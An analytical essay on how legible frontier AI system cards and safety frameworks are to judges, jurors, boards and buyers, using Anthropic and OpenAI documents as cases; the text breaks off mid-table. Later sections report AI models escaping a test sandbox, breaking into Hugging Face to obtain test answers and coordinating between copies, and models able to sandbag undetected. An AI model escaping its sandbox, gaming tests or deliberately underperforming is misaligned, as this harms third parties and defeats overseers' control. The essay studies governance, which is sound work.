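# Can courts, juries and boards understand and use frontier AI safety documents?

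## The documents and the people who must decide by them

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, publish documents about the dangers of those models. A system card, which some developers call a model card or a safety report, accompanies a particular model and describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the protections it added. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out in advance which dangers the developer will test for and what it will do at each level of danger. Each level, called a capability threshold, describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold triggers stated protections or a halt.

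Specialists wrote most of these documents for other specialists. But lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research center. Judges, juries, boards and purchasing departments may now have to read what a developer wrote, and they might not know what a virology benchmark is.

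### How the documents fit together

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) of September 1 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is on general release and blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, which is available only to vetted people and organizations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successors it announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

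The framework behind the September card is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8. Its central table has three columns. The left column lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one for AI that automates research. The middle column lists what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold, and the right column lists what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the right column, so a lawyer would be wrong to quote that column as the company's promise.

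A model reaches the lowest of the weapons thresholds, which Anthropic calls CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. In the middle column, Anthropic commits to maintaining a list of protections, including automatic filters that screen conversations, bounties for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model itself. The finding about a particular model is in the card, where Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, that it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it did, and that it applies the protections. It describes the residual risk, or the risk that remains after safeguards, as "low, but still not negligible," and refers the reader to another document for the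 reasons.

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. A risk report covers all the company's models, comes out every three to six months, and gives the overall argument about how much danger they pose. In the system card for each new model, Anthropic states whether that model changes the last report's assessment. Its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and a footnote explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than any statute's definition. A reader who applied California's definition to the policy would misread it. Even a modest claim, such as that Anthropic can responsibly sell this model despite the model's knowledge of existing bioweapons, is therefore spread across four documents. Its definition is in the policy, its evidence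 in the system card, much of its justification in the risk report, and its legal form in the compliance framework.

### Where they came from, and how long they have grown

The system card descends from the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and reports how well it performs under different conditions. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2019. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These varied in content: nine contained capability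 thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting a release. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, still listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Most of this activity remained voluntary, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

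The cards have been long for some time. Anthropic's September card is about 210 pages, and its June card, for the previous Fable and Mythos, was 319. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June card by an experienced reader of such documents, says it will gloss over whatever had not changed much. The August risk report has more than sixty pages on the danger of misaligned models alone. The main text of the Responsible Scaling Policy is much shorter, at 17 pages.

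The documents also change. Anthropic lists nine versions of the policy in its changelog, five of them from 2026. The company corrected the June card two days after publishing it, and the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models includes several figures that had been labeled with the wrong model's name. Most of the corrections were trivial, and the company deserves credit for keeping a public changelog. Still, anyone who wants to hold a developer to what it wrote must first establish which version was in force on the relevant date.

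### Four readers

A judge decides what evidence the jury will hear and what the law requires. With the September card, the judge has to decide questions such as whether "low, but still not negligible" is a statement of fact or puffery, meaning language too vague or promotional for a court to treat as a factual claim. The judge also decides whether a witness who offers to explain the virology scores has a reliable enough method to be heard. These decisions don't require the judge to work out whether Mythos 5.1 could help a chemistry graduate build a weapon.

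Jurors decide whether the facts are proved, such as whether the filter was running on the day someone got dangerous help from the model, or whether the company believed what it wrote about the remaining risk. They decide from what the lawyers and witnesses present, and are not supposed to do their own research on subjects such as pathogens.

A company's board of directors must choose whether to approve what management proposes or to intervene. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report, then send the board their decision, the report and the internal feedback. They need the board's explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the same danger anyway. So a director will usually be reading about a decision someone else has already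 made, and must judge whether anything in the report is bad enough to justify intervening.

The purchaser, such as a hospital or bank, decides whether to buy and on what terms. The first difficulty is matching the document to the product. A hospital that buys Fable 5.1 will find that Anthropic ran its biological tests on Mythos 5.1, and some of them on an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. This is a sensible way to measure the model's underlying danger, but the hospital can learn little from it about what Fable will refuse to do for the hospital's researchers.

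The four also read the documents at different times. The director and the purchaser read them before anything has gone wrong and have to guess what might. By the time a judge and jury see the same page, there has usually been some harm or a broken promise, and a hedge that once looked prudent may look like evasion or a sign that the developer knew of the danger.

### What makes a safety document legible

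Here, a legible document is one whose reader can find the claim, tell what would make it false, tell whether it was met, and see what follows if it was not. In practice, a document may make some of these easy and others hard.

It can be hard to tell what a safety document claims. On page 2 of the September card, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities." On page 15 the company says only that it treats the model that way out of caution, and on page 23 it concludes from the tests that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The differences hardly matter for Anthropic's own purposes, because it applies the same protections on any of these readings, but they would matter to a juror who had to decide whether the company knew its product could help someone make a weapon.

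The middle two parts, what would make a claim false and whether that condition was met, can go very well even when the subject is highly technical. Anthropic's evaluations include two long virology tasks that test whether a model can plan the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus. Anthropic defined a "notable" result as a score above 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. A reader with no training in biology can check that both scores are notable, but can't tell what follows from them, because a notable score does not by itself put a model over the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic weighs it with all the other evidence and gives no rule for the weighing.

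Consequences were easier to see in older frameworks. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had an explicit rule for release. The company could deploy a model if its abilities fell far enough short of the thresholds, or if they had passed one and Anthropic had installed the required safeguards and done a follow-up assessment. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommends for everyone. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while careless ones went on, the world could end up less safe. That may well be right as strategy, but it makes the consequences harder to see. Anthropic now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, such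 as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it describes the goals in its separate safety roadmap as "not hard commitments."

A claim can be easy to read and still be hard to test. One of the main claims in the August risk report is "Expected harm from known misalignment is low." The sentence is easy to understand once a reader knows that misalignment means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. But on its own it gives no figure for "low," and no single event, even a serious accident, would show it to be false, because low expected harm is compatible with an occasional bad outcome. Someone could still challenge the argument behind it.

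Compare a passage in the policy that most people would have to read twice. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if, among other conditions, it sees or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities. In a footnote Anthropic explains that this means as much progress in one year as the old pace would bring in two. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and the efficiency of algorithms triples too. Together they give a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply, so double the rate of progress is 9 × 9, an 81-fold gain in one year, where an unwarned reader would probably have said 18. The sentence is hard, and it is also definite: someone with the measurements could find it false. (Getting the measurements is another matter, and critics already dispute the company's view that it has not reached this threshold.)

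A commitment can be both plain and testable. Anthropic, for example, undertakes to publish a risk report every three to six months, and a reader can check the publication dates to see whether it did.

A claim that is easy to understand may still be poor evidence. In another biology test, the model has to design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. A model must succeed on all ten chosen pathogens to reach even the "low concern" threshold, and Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one. Anthropic doubts that the test is very informative about real viruses and intends to drop it, so a juror could understand the result correctly and still be misled by it.

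### Whether outsiders should be reading them at all

One could reasonably object that safety documents need not be written for lay readers. Hospital charts and engineers' load calculations are not written for jurors, and courts manage with both because physicians and engineers explain them. On this view, a system card should be as technical as its subject requires, and a director who doesn't understand it needs a good adviser.

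This is partly true, as the second biological threshold, CB-2, shows. It concerns models that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic explains in footnotes that such a team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and that the "small number" of world-leading specialists could be hundreds. An editor simplifying the page would cut those notes first, making the threshold easier to read but less precise.

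Anthropic also seems to have specialists in mind when it decides what to redact. A public risk report counts as significantly redacted if it lacks information that "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important. Outside reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous abilities and with the ways those tests mislead. METR has already done some of this reading for other people, publishing reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and of a separate report on sabotage by an earlier Claude model. But the policy requires outside review of a risk report in only two cases. Anthropic must arrange one if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receives the risk reports along with the board, asks for it, though that review may stay private or cover only part of a report. It must also arrange a full review when a report is significantly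 redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold, but the company's own officers, board or trust judge the redactions.

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a proposal for legislation, Anthropic said that published frameworks would keep governments and the public informed, as well as researchers. It also proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework. A court would ultimately have to decide whether a given statement was a lie, so the proposal requires someone outside the field to read these documents, even if an expert helps.

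The objection also overlooks that an expert can explain only what a document contains. Zvi Mowshowitz has reviewed many system cards and is one of their most practiced readers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agreed with Anthropic that its newest model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but wrote, "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." If he cannot find that number, a board's adviser is unlikely to find it either.

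A defender of technical records could accept all of that and reply that Anthropic should then give specialists a better document, but that this is no reason to write for jurors. That reply is fair, but it is more convincing for courts, which have a settled procedure for hearing experts, than for a hospital's purchasing office, which may have nobody to ask. It also assumes that an expert who understands a system card can explain it accurately to a jury, which depends on the jurors as much as on the card.

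## How a system card reaches its conclusions, and where a reader loses the thread

On page 16 of its September card, Anthropic writes, "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." The company thinks the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. To check that conclusion, a reader has to follow the argument from the tests, through the comparisons used to interpret the scores, to the judgment about the threshold, and then to the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision to release. The early steps hold up rather well, although they are the most technical, and the problems come in the later steps, where the prose is easier to read.

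### Two tests and their yardsticks

Two automated tests are relevant to CB-2, both from a partnership with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In one, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each paired with a laboratory measurement, but isn't told what was measured. It must predict the measurements for another set of sequences, then design new sequences that would produce the highest measurement possible. It has two hours, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Anthropic had the model attempt the test eight times.

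A score on such a task is hard to interpret by itself, so Anthropic compares it with the scores of 57 people who have taken Dyno's test since 2018, all from the top of the US job market for biologists with machine-learning skills. A model passes Anthropic's lower mark if its average score beats three-quarters of these people, and the higher mark if it beats the best of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark on both halves of the task. On prediction it also beat nine-tenths of the people, and one of its eight attempts beat them all.

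Anthropic reports a pass only on the lower mark, but its conclusion that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" might lead a reader to suppose that it passed the higher one. Whether the average or the best attempt matters more depends on who is using the model. A team of weapon makers could run it eight times and keep the best answer, if they could tell which it was.

In the other test, the model is given 1,000 unpublished variants of the protein shell of a harmless virus, which gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. It estimates how likely each variant is to assemble properly. Its score is the chance that it rates a working shell above a broken one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The threshold was the score of ESM-2, an existing program for analyzing proteins, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded it by reasoning alone. There are no human scores for comparison.

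An outsider can check little of this, partly for good reason. Dyno has not published the sequences, so the model cannot have memorized them, but nobody else can repeat the test either. Dyno graded the RNA answers with the same rubric it uses for people, which makes the comparison more credible. There is still some reason to doubt that two hours and a million tokens were enough to show the model's best performance. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens and supplied eight graded attempts by an older model to learn from. Anthropic reasonably notes that these results are not comparable with the human ones, because the people had no earlier attempts to study, so a reader can compare the model with people only on its lower scores.

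### From the scores to the threshold

Mythos 5.1 passed a mark on both tests, but Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold. The result and the conclusion are consistent because Anthropic treats each test as a "necessary but insufficient" indicator. A model that could replace the rare specialists should pass, but so might many models that could not. Failing would therefore have been good evidence that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, but passing doesn't show whether it is above or below. Anthropic needs other grounds for its conclusion.

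The conclusion rests on experts' ratings of the model's help. Specialists in chemical and biological defense, virology and biosecurity worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its contribution from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights a world-leading expert might offer. The definition of a 4 is close to that of the threshold, and Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given any model that rating. The biologists' median was 2, meaning specific help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, a 3 on the scale, and the other gave it 0.

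Those three ratings have a median of 3 and a mean of 2. Both figures are correct, and opposing lawyers could each cite the one that suited their case. A jury could not tell from either figure alone that one of the three chemists found the model useless.

Another exercise suggests, if anything, the opposite. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned a defense against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the rest, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which helped run the exercise, concluded that generalists largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, and Anthropic agrees.

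That result does not show that the model has crossed the threshold for replacing scarce expertise, though a reader who sees the two together could think it does. The threshold concerns world-leading specialists, and a doctorate in plant disease does not by itself make someone a world-leading specialist. All the teams also had the model, so the comparison shows how much a specialist adds to a team that already has it. The main evidence of how much the model helps a generalist is the participants' own opinion: seven of nine said they could not have completed the task without it.

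Anthropic's conclusion rested on the model's faults. The model rarely had a new idea, accepted whatever framing the user gave it, got quantities wrong by factors of ten, and offered doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors than people who did not. Anthropic's central argument, which is a good one, is that if a team needs an expert to check the model's work, the model has not replaced the expert.

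Still, readers must take more on trust at this step than at any other. Anthropic calls the faults "disqualifying" but gives no rule for how mild they would have to be to stop being so. The card for Mythos 5.2 has more numbers but, judging from the passages Mowshowitz quotes, no such rule either. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for a weaker Claude model, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Nobody outside the company can say whether an estimate of 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz is not convinced that, when a model does cross the line, this method will catch it in time.

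The experts may also have tested the wrong version. On page 15, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final Mythos 5.1. Two pages later it explains that several scores come from the earlier helpful-only version, which most of the people in the exercises also used. Anthropic suspects that the faults are somewhat worse in the earlier version. If so, the experts saw a model that was worse at science than the one the company released, and the evidence tends to understate the danger. Anthropic acknowledges this and says it is modestly less confident as a result.

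Anthropic also treats doubt differently at the two biological thresholds. At CB-1, doubt led it to treat the model as over the threshold. Anthropic also holds its CB-2 judgment "with some uncertainty", but it treats the model as under that threshold. The evidence against CB-2 is probably stronger, which would justify the difference, but a reader cannot see how much doubt it takes for Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold.

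The public does not have all the evidence on the threshold for automated research. Anthropic reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, but says it redacted many of those measures from the public risk report. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold met.

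### Safeguards, remaining risk and release

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, but still applied the expanded limits on risky biology research that it had chosen for the previous Mythos. These limits go beyond those on its weaker models. This will puzzle a reader who has learned from the framework that thresholds trigger protections. The decision is cautious and sensible, but it means that nobody can infer what the company believed from the safeguards it applied. A juror could easily take the extra protection as an admission that the model had crossed the threshold.

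The remaining risk is harder to determine. Anthropic grades it for CB-1, but for CB-2 the card's conclusion moves from the faults to the safeguards without grading the risk that remains. In the August risk report, Anthropic grades the danger of misalignment in words, and it is not obvious how the grades combine. One of the main claims is that hidden, severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely." Four supporting claims have weaker grades, two of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely." Together they can support the stronger grade only if they are at least partly independent. If all four would fail together, for example because the model is good at hiding its aims, the main claim is not much better supported than the strongest of the four.

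In the September card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A purchaser who reads only "low" will be reassured, even though the assessment has worsened.

The case for release is mostly a comparison with the previous model. Mythos 5.1 is modestly more capable than Mythos 5 and has much the same faults, and Fable 5.1 is released with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. This is a reasonable argument for a single release, but modest gains accumulate. A director who wants to know how much more capable the models have become since someone last made the case from scratch will also have to read the earlier cards.

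### What zero failures can show

Much of a system card consists of reports that something did not happen. For instance, Anthropic writes that its monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model). Such reports are easy to read, but readers can easily overrate them, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

Suppose a developer asks a model for dangerous help fifty times, and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of fifty refusals in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance is 61% if p is 1%, and 22% if p is 3%. It falls to 5% only when p reaches about 5.8%. So at the usual 95% level of confidence, zero failures in fifty trials still allows a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

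Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the limit. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that received a million such requests would still give dangerous help a thousand times.

The 6% is an upper bound on the model's failure rate, not an estimate of it. A plaintiff's lawyer would be wrong to tell a jury that the model fails six times in a hundred, and a defendant's lawyer would be just as wrong to say that it never fails.

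The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Fifty rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to fifty. Attackers also choose their words and try again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for this in one test, which gave automated attackers a fixed number of attempts and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every one.

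In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in a web page or other outside material, up from 96.23%. That gain of less than four percentage points is a large improvement, because it cut the failure rate from one in 27 to one in 476. But if each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 330 of them would still have even odds of getting through at least once.

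A percentage without a total can mislead in the same way. Anthropic writes in its summary that certain misbehavior, such as working around safety filters, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, but it gives no total there. If it monitored ten million outputs, that could be several hundred cases.

### Not observed, or ruled out

A single clear success shows that a model has a dangerous ability, but a developer can rule the ability out only if it has reason to think its tests would have revealed it. Anthropic concedes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "challenging and error-prone," even for experienced researchers, so a model may do poorly on a test because of how the testers used it.

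The model itself may also be the cause. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on tests, could do so without being detected. Six days after publishing the card, the company added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." It deserves credit for the addition, but anyone who downloaded the card earlier has a copy without the warning.

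The wording of a card often blurs the difference between what a model did in testing and what it can do. In the card for an earlier group of models, GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that two of them could find weaknesses in software and pieces of an attack but in testing were "unable" to do the whole job by themselves. That word accurately describes the test results, but a reader who takes it as a description of the models goes further than the evidence. OpenAI was more careful in its August 2025 card for GPT-5, where it wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It added that, as a precaution, it was treating the model as "High" in that area, the level at which its framework calls for special safeguards. A lay reader can see from this what the company did not know and how it responded.

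Test results also depend on whether the safeguards were on, an issue the hospital buying Fable 5.1 has already faced. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 20% of test conversations, and a filter stops 95% of those answers. Harmful help then gets through in 1% of conversations. Both figures are true, but the 20% figure is the one that matters if someone steals the model or defeats the filter.

In the Astra card, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk the model out of its refusals, without the safeguards it uses in its products. But it kept its protections for users under 18 in place when it tested how the model treats them. It also warns that it deliberately chose hard cases, so the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. This information is in the text near each set of scores, so a lawyer who shows only the table in court will leave it out.

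### What researchers have measured

One card could be unusually hard to follow, so we also need to know how common these gaps are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasons for each of the 780 pairings of a company with a criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. They also calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

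| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |

The scores measure the commitments a company makes on paper, which may differ from what it does. They don't measure clarity, so a company that plainly said it would take no precautions would score close to zero. Anthropic has rewritten its framework since it was scored.

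Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. The companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A "low" risk in a system card is hard to assess partly because the reader has no stated maximum to compare it with. The researchers favor a scheme in which a company pairs each measurable sign of danger with a measurable strength of protection, so that an outsider could check one against the other. They also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

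Requirements engineers turn what people want from a system into testable statements. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues did this for OpenAI's roughly sixty-page card in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*. Two annotators, one versed in AI safety and one in machine learning, collected 74 claims. With a third expert, they then inferred the requirement each claim was meant to satisfy, arriving at 22 requirements.

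Of the 74 claims, 29 supported the requirement on chemical and biological danger, and only one supported the requirement that GPT-5 "shall be fair." Half the evidence on chemical and biological danger concerned safeguards. On fairness, OpenAI named a test of bias and reported the results but did not define the term. Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models. Such comparisons are easy to test, but a model can be safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough.

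The annotators also had to define some terms themselves because they found no definitions in the card. They did this for four of the seven terms in the printed part of their glossary, including "safeguard" and "sycophantic behavior." They used Wikipedia to define "sycophantic behavior."

Some of the requirements that Khuu and colleagues inferred are odd. One is that GPT-5 should "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope," although OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger. Another is that the model should have "little to no" chemical or biological capability, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to treat it as High in that area. The three specialists seem to have misunderstood the card in places too, after about ten hours of meetings on its claims. This is only one team and one card, but it gives little reason to think a juror would do better.

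Neither study tested a document on jurors, judges or directors, so neither shows what they would understand from it. A readability score would not show that either. The common Flesch-Kincaid formula converts the length of sentences and words into a US school grade. It gives about grade 7 to the August risk report's claim that "Expected harm from known misalignment is low," and about grade 24 to the forty-word sentence in which Anthropic defines CB-2. Yet the CB-2 sentence gives a reader far more to test a model against. A better experiment would be to show jurors both sentences and ask them what would make each one false.

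## When a threshold can be read two ways

A capability threshold works like a legal rule, and twice in 2026 critics accused OpenAI of failing to apply one of its own thresholds. Both sides were working from the same text, but they disagreed in February about what a threshold required of the company and in July about whether a model had reached one.

That text was version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations," for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well defended) targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. Critical is harder to reach, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during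 development.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had skipped the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The California law at issue, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

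The disputed clause is in a table whose columns list each ability, the harm it could cause and the safeguards required. In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" (extensive use of the model inside the company). The condition about autonomy is not in that entry but one column to the left, in the description of the harm. OpenAI writes there that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability," a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. A separate table defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause High-level harm, without a human directing it.

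The critics take the safeguards column as it stands. OpenAI carries the condition over from the harm column. For this clause alone, the two readings give these results:

| High for cybersecurity? | Long-range autonomy? | Safeguards required, on the critics' reading | Safeguards required, on OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | **Yes** | **No** |
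| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The readings differ only for a model that is High and lacks long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI gave its interpretation in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and "could give the impression that safeguards will be required" for any internal use of a High model. It had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and said it would make this more explicit in future versions of the framework. But the card's introduction describes the High rating as "activating the associated safeguards," so someone who read only the introduction would have no reason to suspect an exception.

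The two sides largely agreed about what OpenAI had done, but disagreed about whether the framework required more. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks." But it thought the monitoring showed that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the clause "doesn't look ambiguous to me." Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, came to the same view.

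The rest of the framework mostly supports them. OpenAI lists a separate response for models with long-range autonomy, which is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High in any area. If the cybersecurity clause also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that response. OpenAI also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that can show a model is adequately safeguarded against misalignment. That suggests OpenAI should present a model's lack of autonomy as evidence in the safeguards report rather than treat it as a reason not to write one.

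OpenAI's reading is still possible. The harm column gives the reason for the safeguards, and it is natural to ask whether a safeguard is needed when that reason is absent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, says that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. At least one careful reader was therefore unsure what the clause required before anyone was accused of breaking it.

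### Judging autonomy without a test for it

OpenAI's reading can be applied only if someone can tell whether a model has long-range autonomy. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the company wrote that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability and had to rely on proxy tests such as TerminalBench. That test measures how well a model does tasks at a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated the ability on such tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

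The card has evidence on both sides. In simulated computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, while its predecessor completed eight, and OpenAI said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours, although the center's own specialists were using it, so it was not working entirely without human direction. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of long, multi-stage attacks. Nobody had said in advance what result would count as long-range autonomy, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI got the answer right.

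The weakest part of OpenAI's position is how it handled this doubt. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High for cybersecurity, but rated it High as a precaution because it could not rule the ability out. It also had no evidence that the model had long-range autonomy, but in that case it concluded that the safeguards were not needed. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, the model would have been in the bottom row of the table, where both readings require the safeguards. Anthropic also treated doubt inconsistently, but it did so across two separate thresholds rather than within a single clause.

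The two conditions also overlap. A model that can automate a whole cyberattack against a defended target already does much of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy. OpenAI's exception therefore makes most sense for a model rated High because it is good at finding security flaws, or only as a precaution.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests in an isolated environment, with many of the usual safeguards off to see the models' full ability. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape onto the internet. They had then broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test.

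Nobody had told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part. Copies of the models that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another and divided up the work. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20. OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs, including an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

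The incident revived the February dispute. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026) that the model "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now" (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). If he was right about the autonomy, OpenAI could no longer rely on its exception.

OpenAI could still rely on the words "large-scale internal deployment," which the framework does not define. Only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" used the research model, according to OpenAI's August technical report. That is small-scale use if one counts people, but perhaps not if one counts the copies of the model at work. A test run also may not be a deployment, because OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers research and internal deployment under separate headings.

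These uncertainties matter because monitoring the models' written reasoning might have helped. OpenAI did not do this in the July tests. It later calculated that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The system it had in July was not as good, so it might have done less well.

### Whether the model was Critical

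The July dispute was mainly about the higher threshold. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, one about finding flaws and the other about planning attacks. The table sets the wording of each beside what happened. (A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

| Words in the definition | What happened in July | What is still arguable |
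|---|---|---|
| **Finding flaws:** "functional zero-day exploits" | The models found and used several | Very little |
| "of all severity levels" | They gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server | Which scale of severity applies, and whether a model must show every level on it |
| "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | They broke into parts of two companies' systems | How many is "many," and which systems are "critical" |
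| "without human intervention" | OpenAI says no human directed them | Very little |
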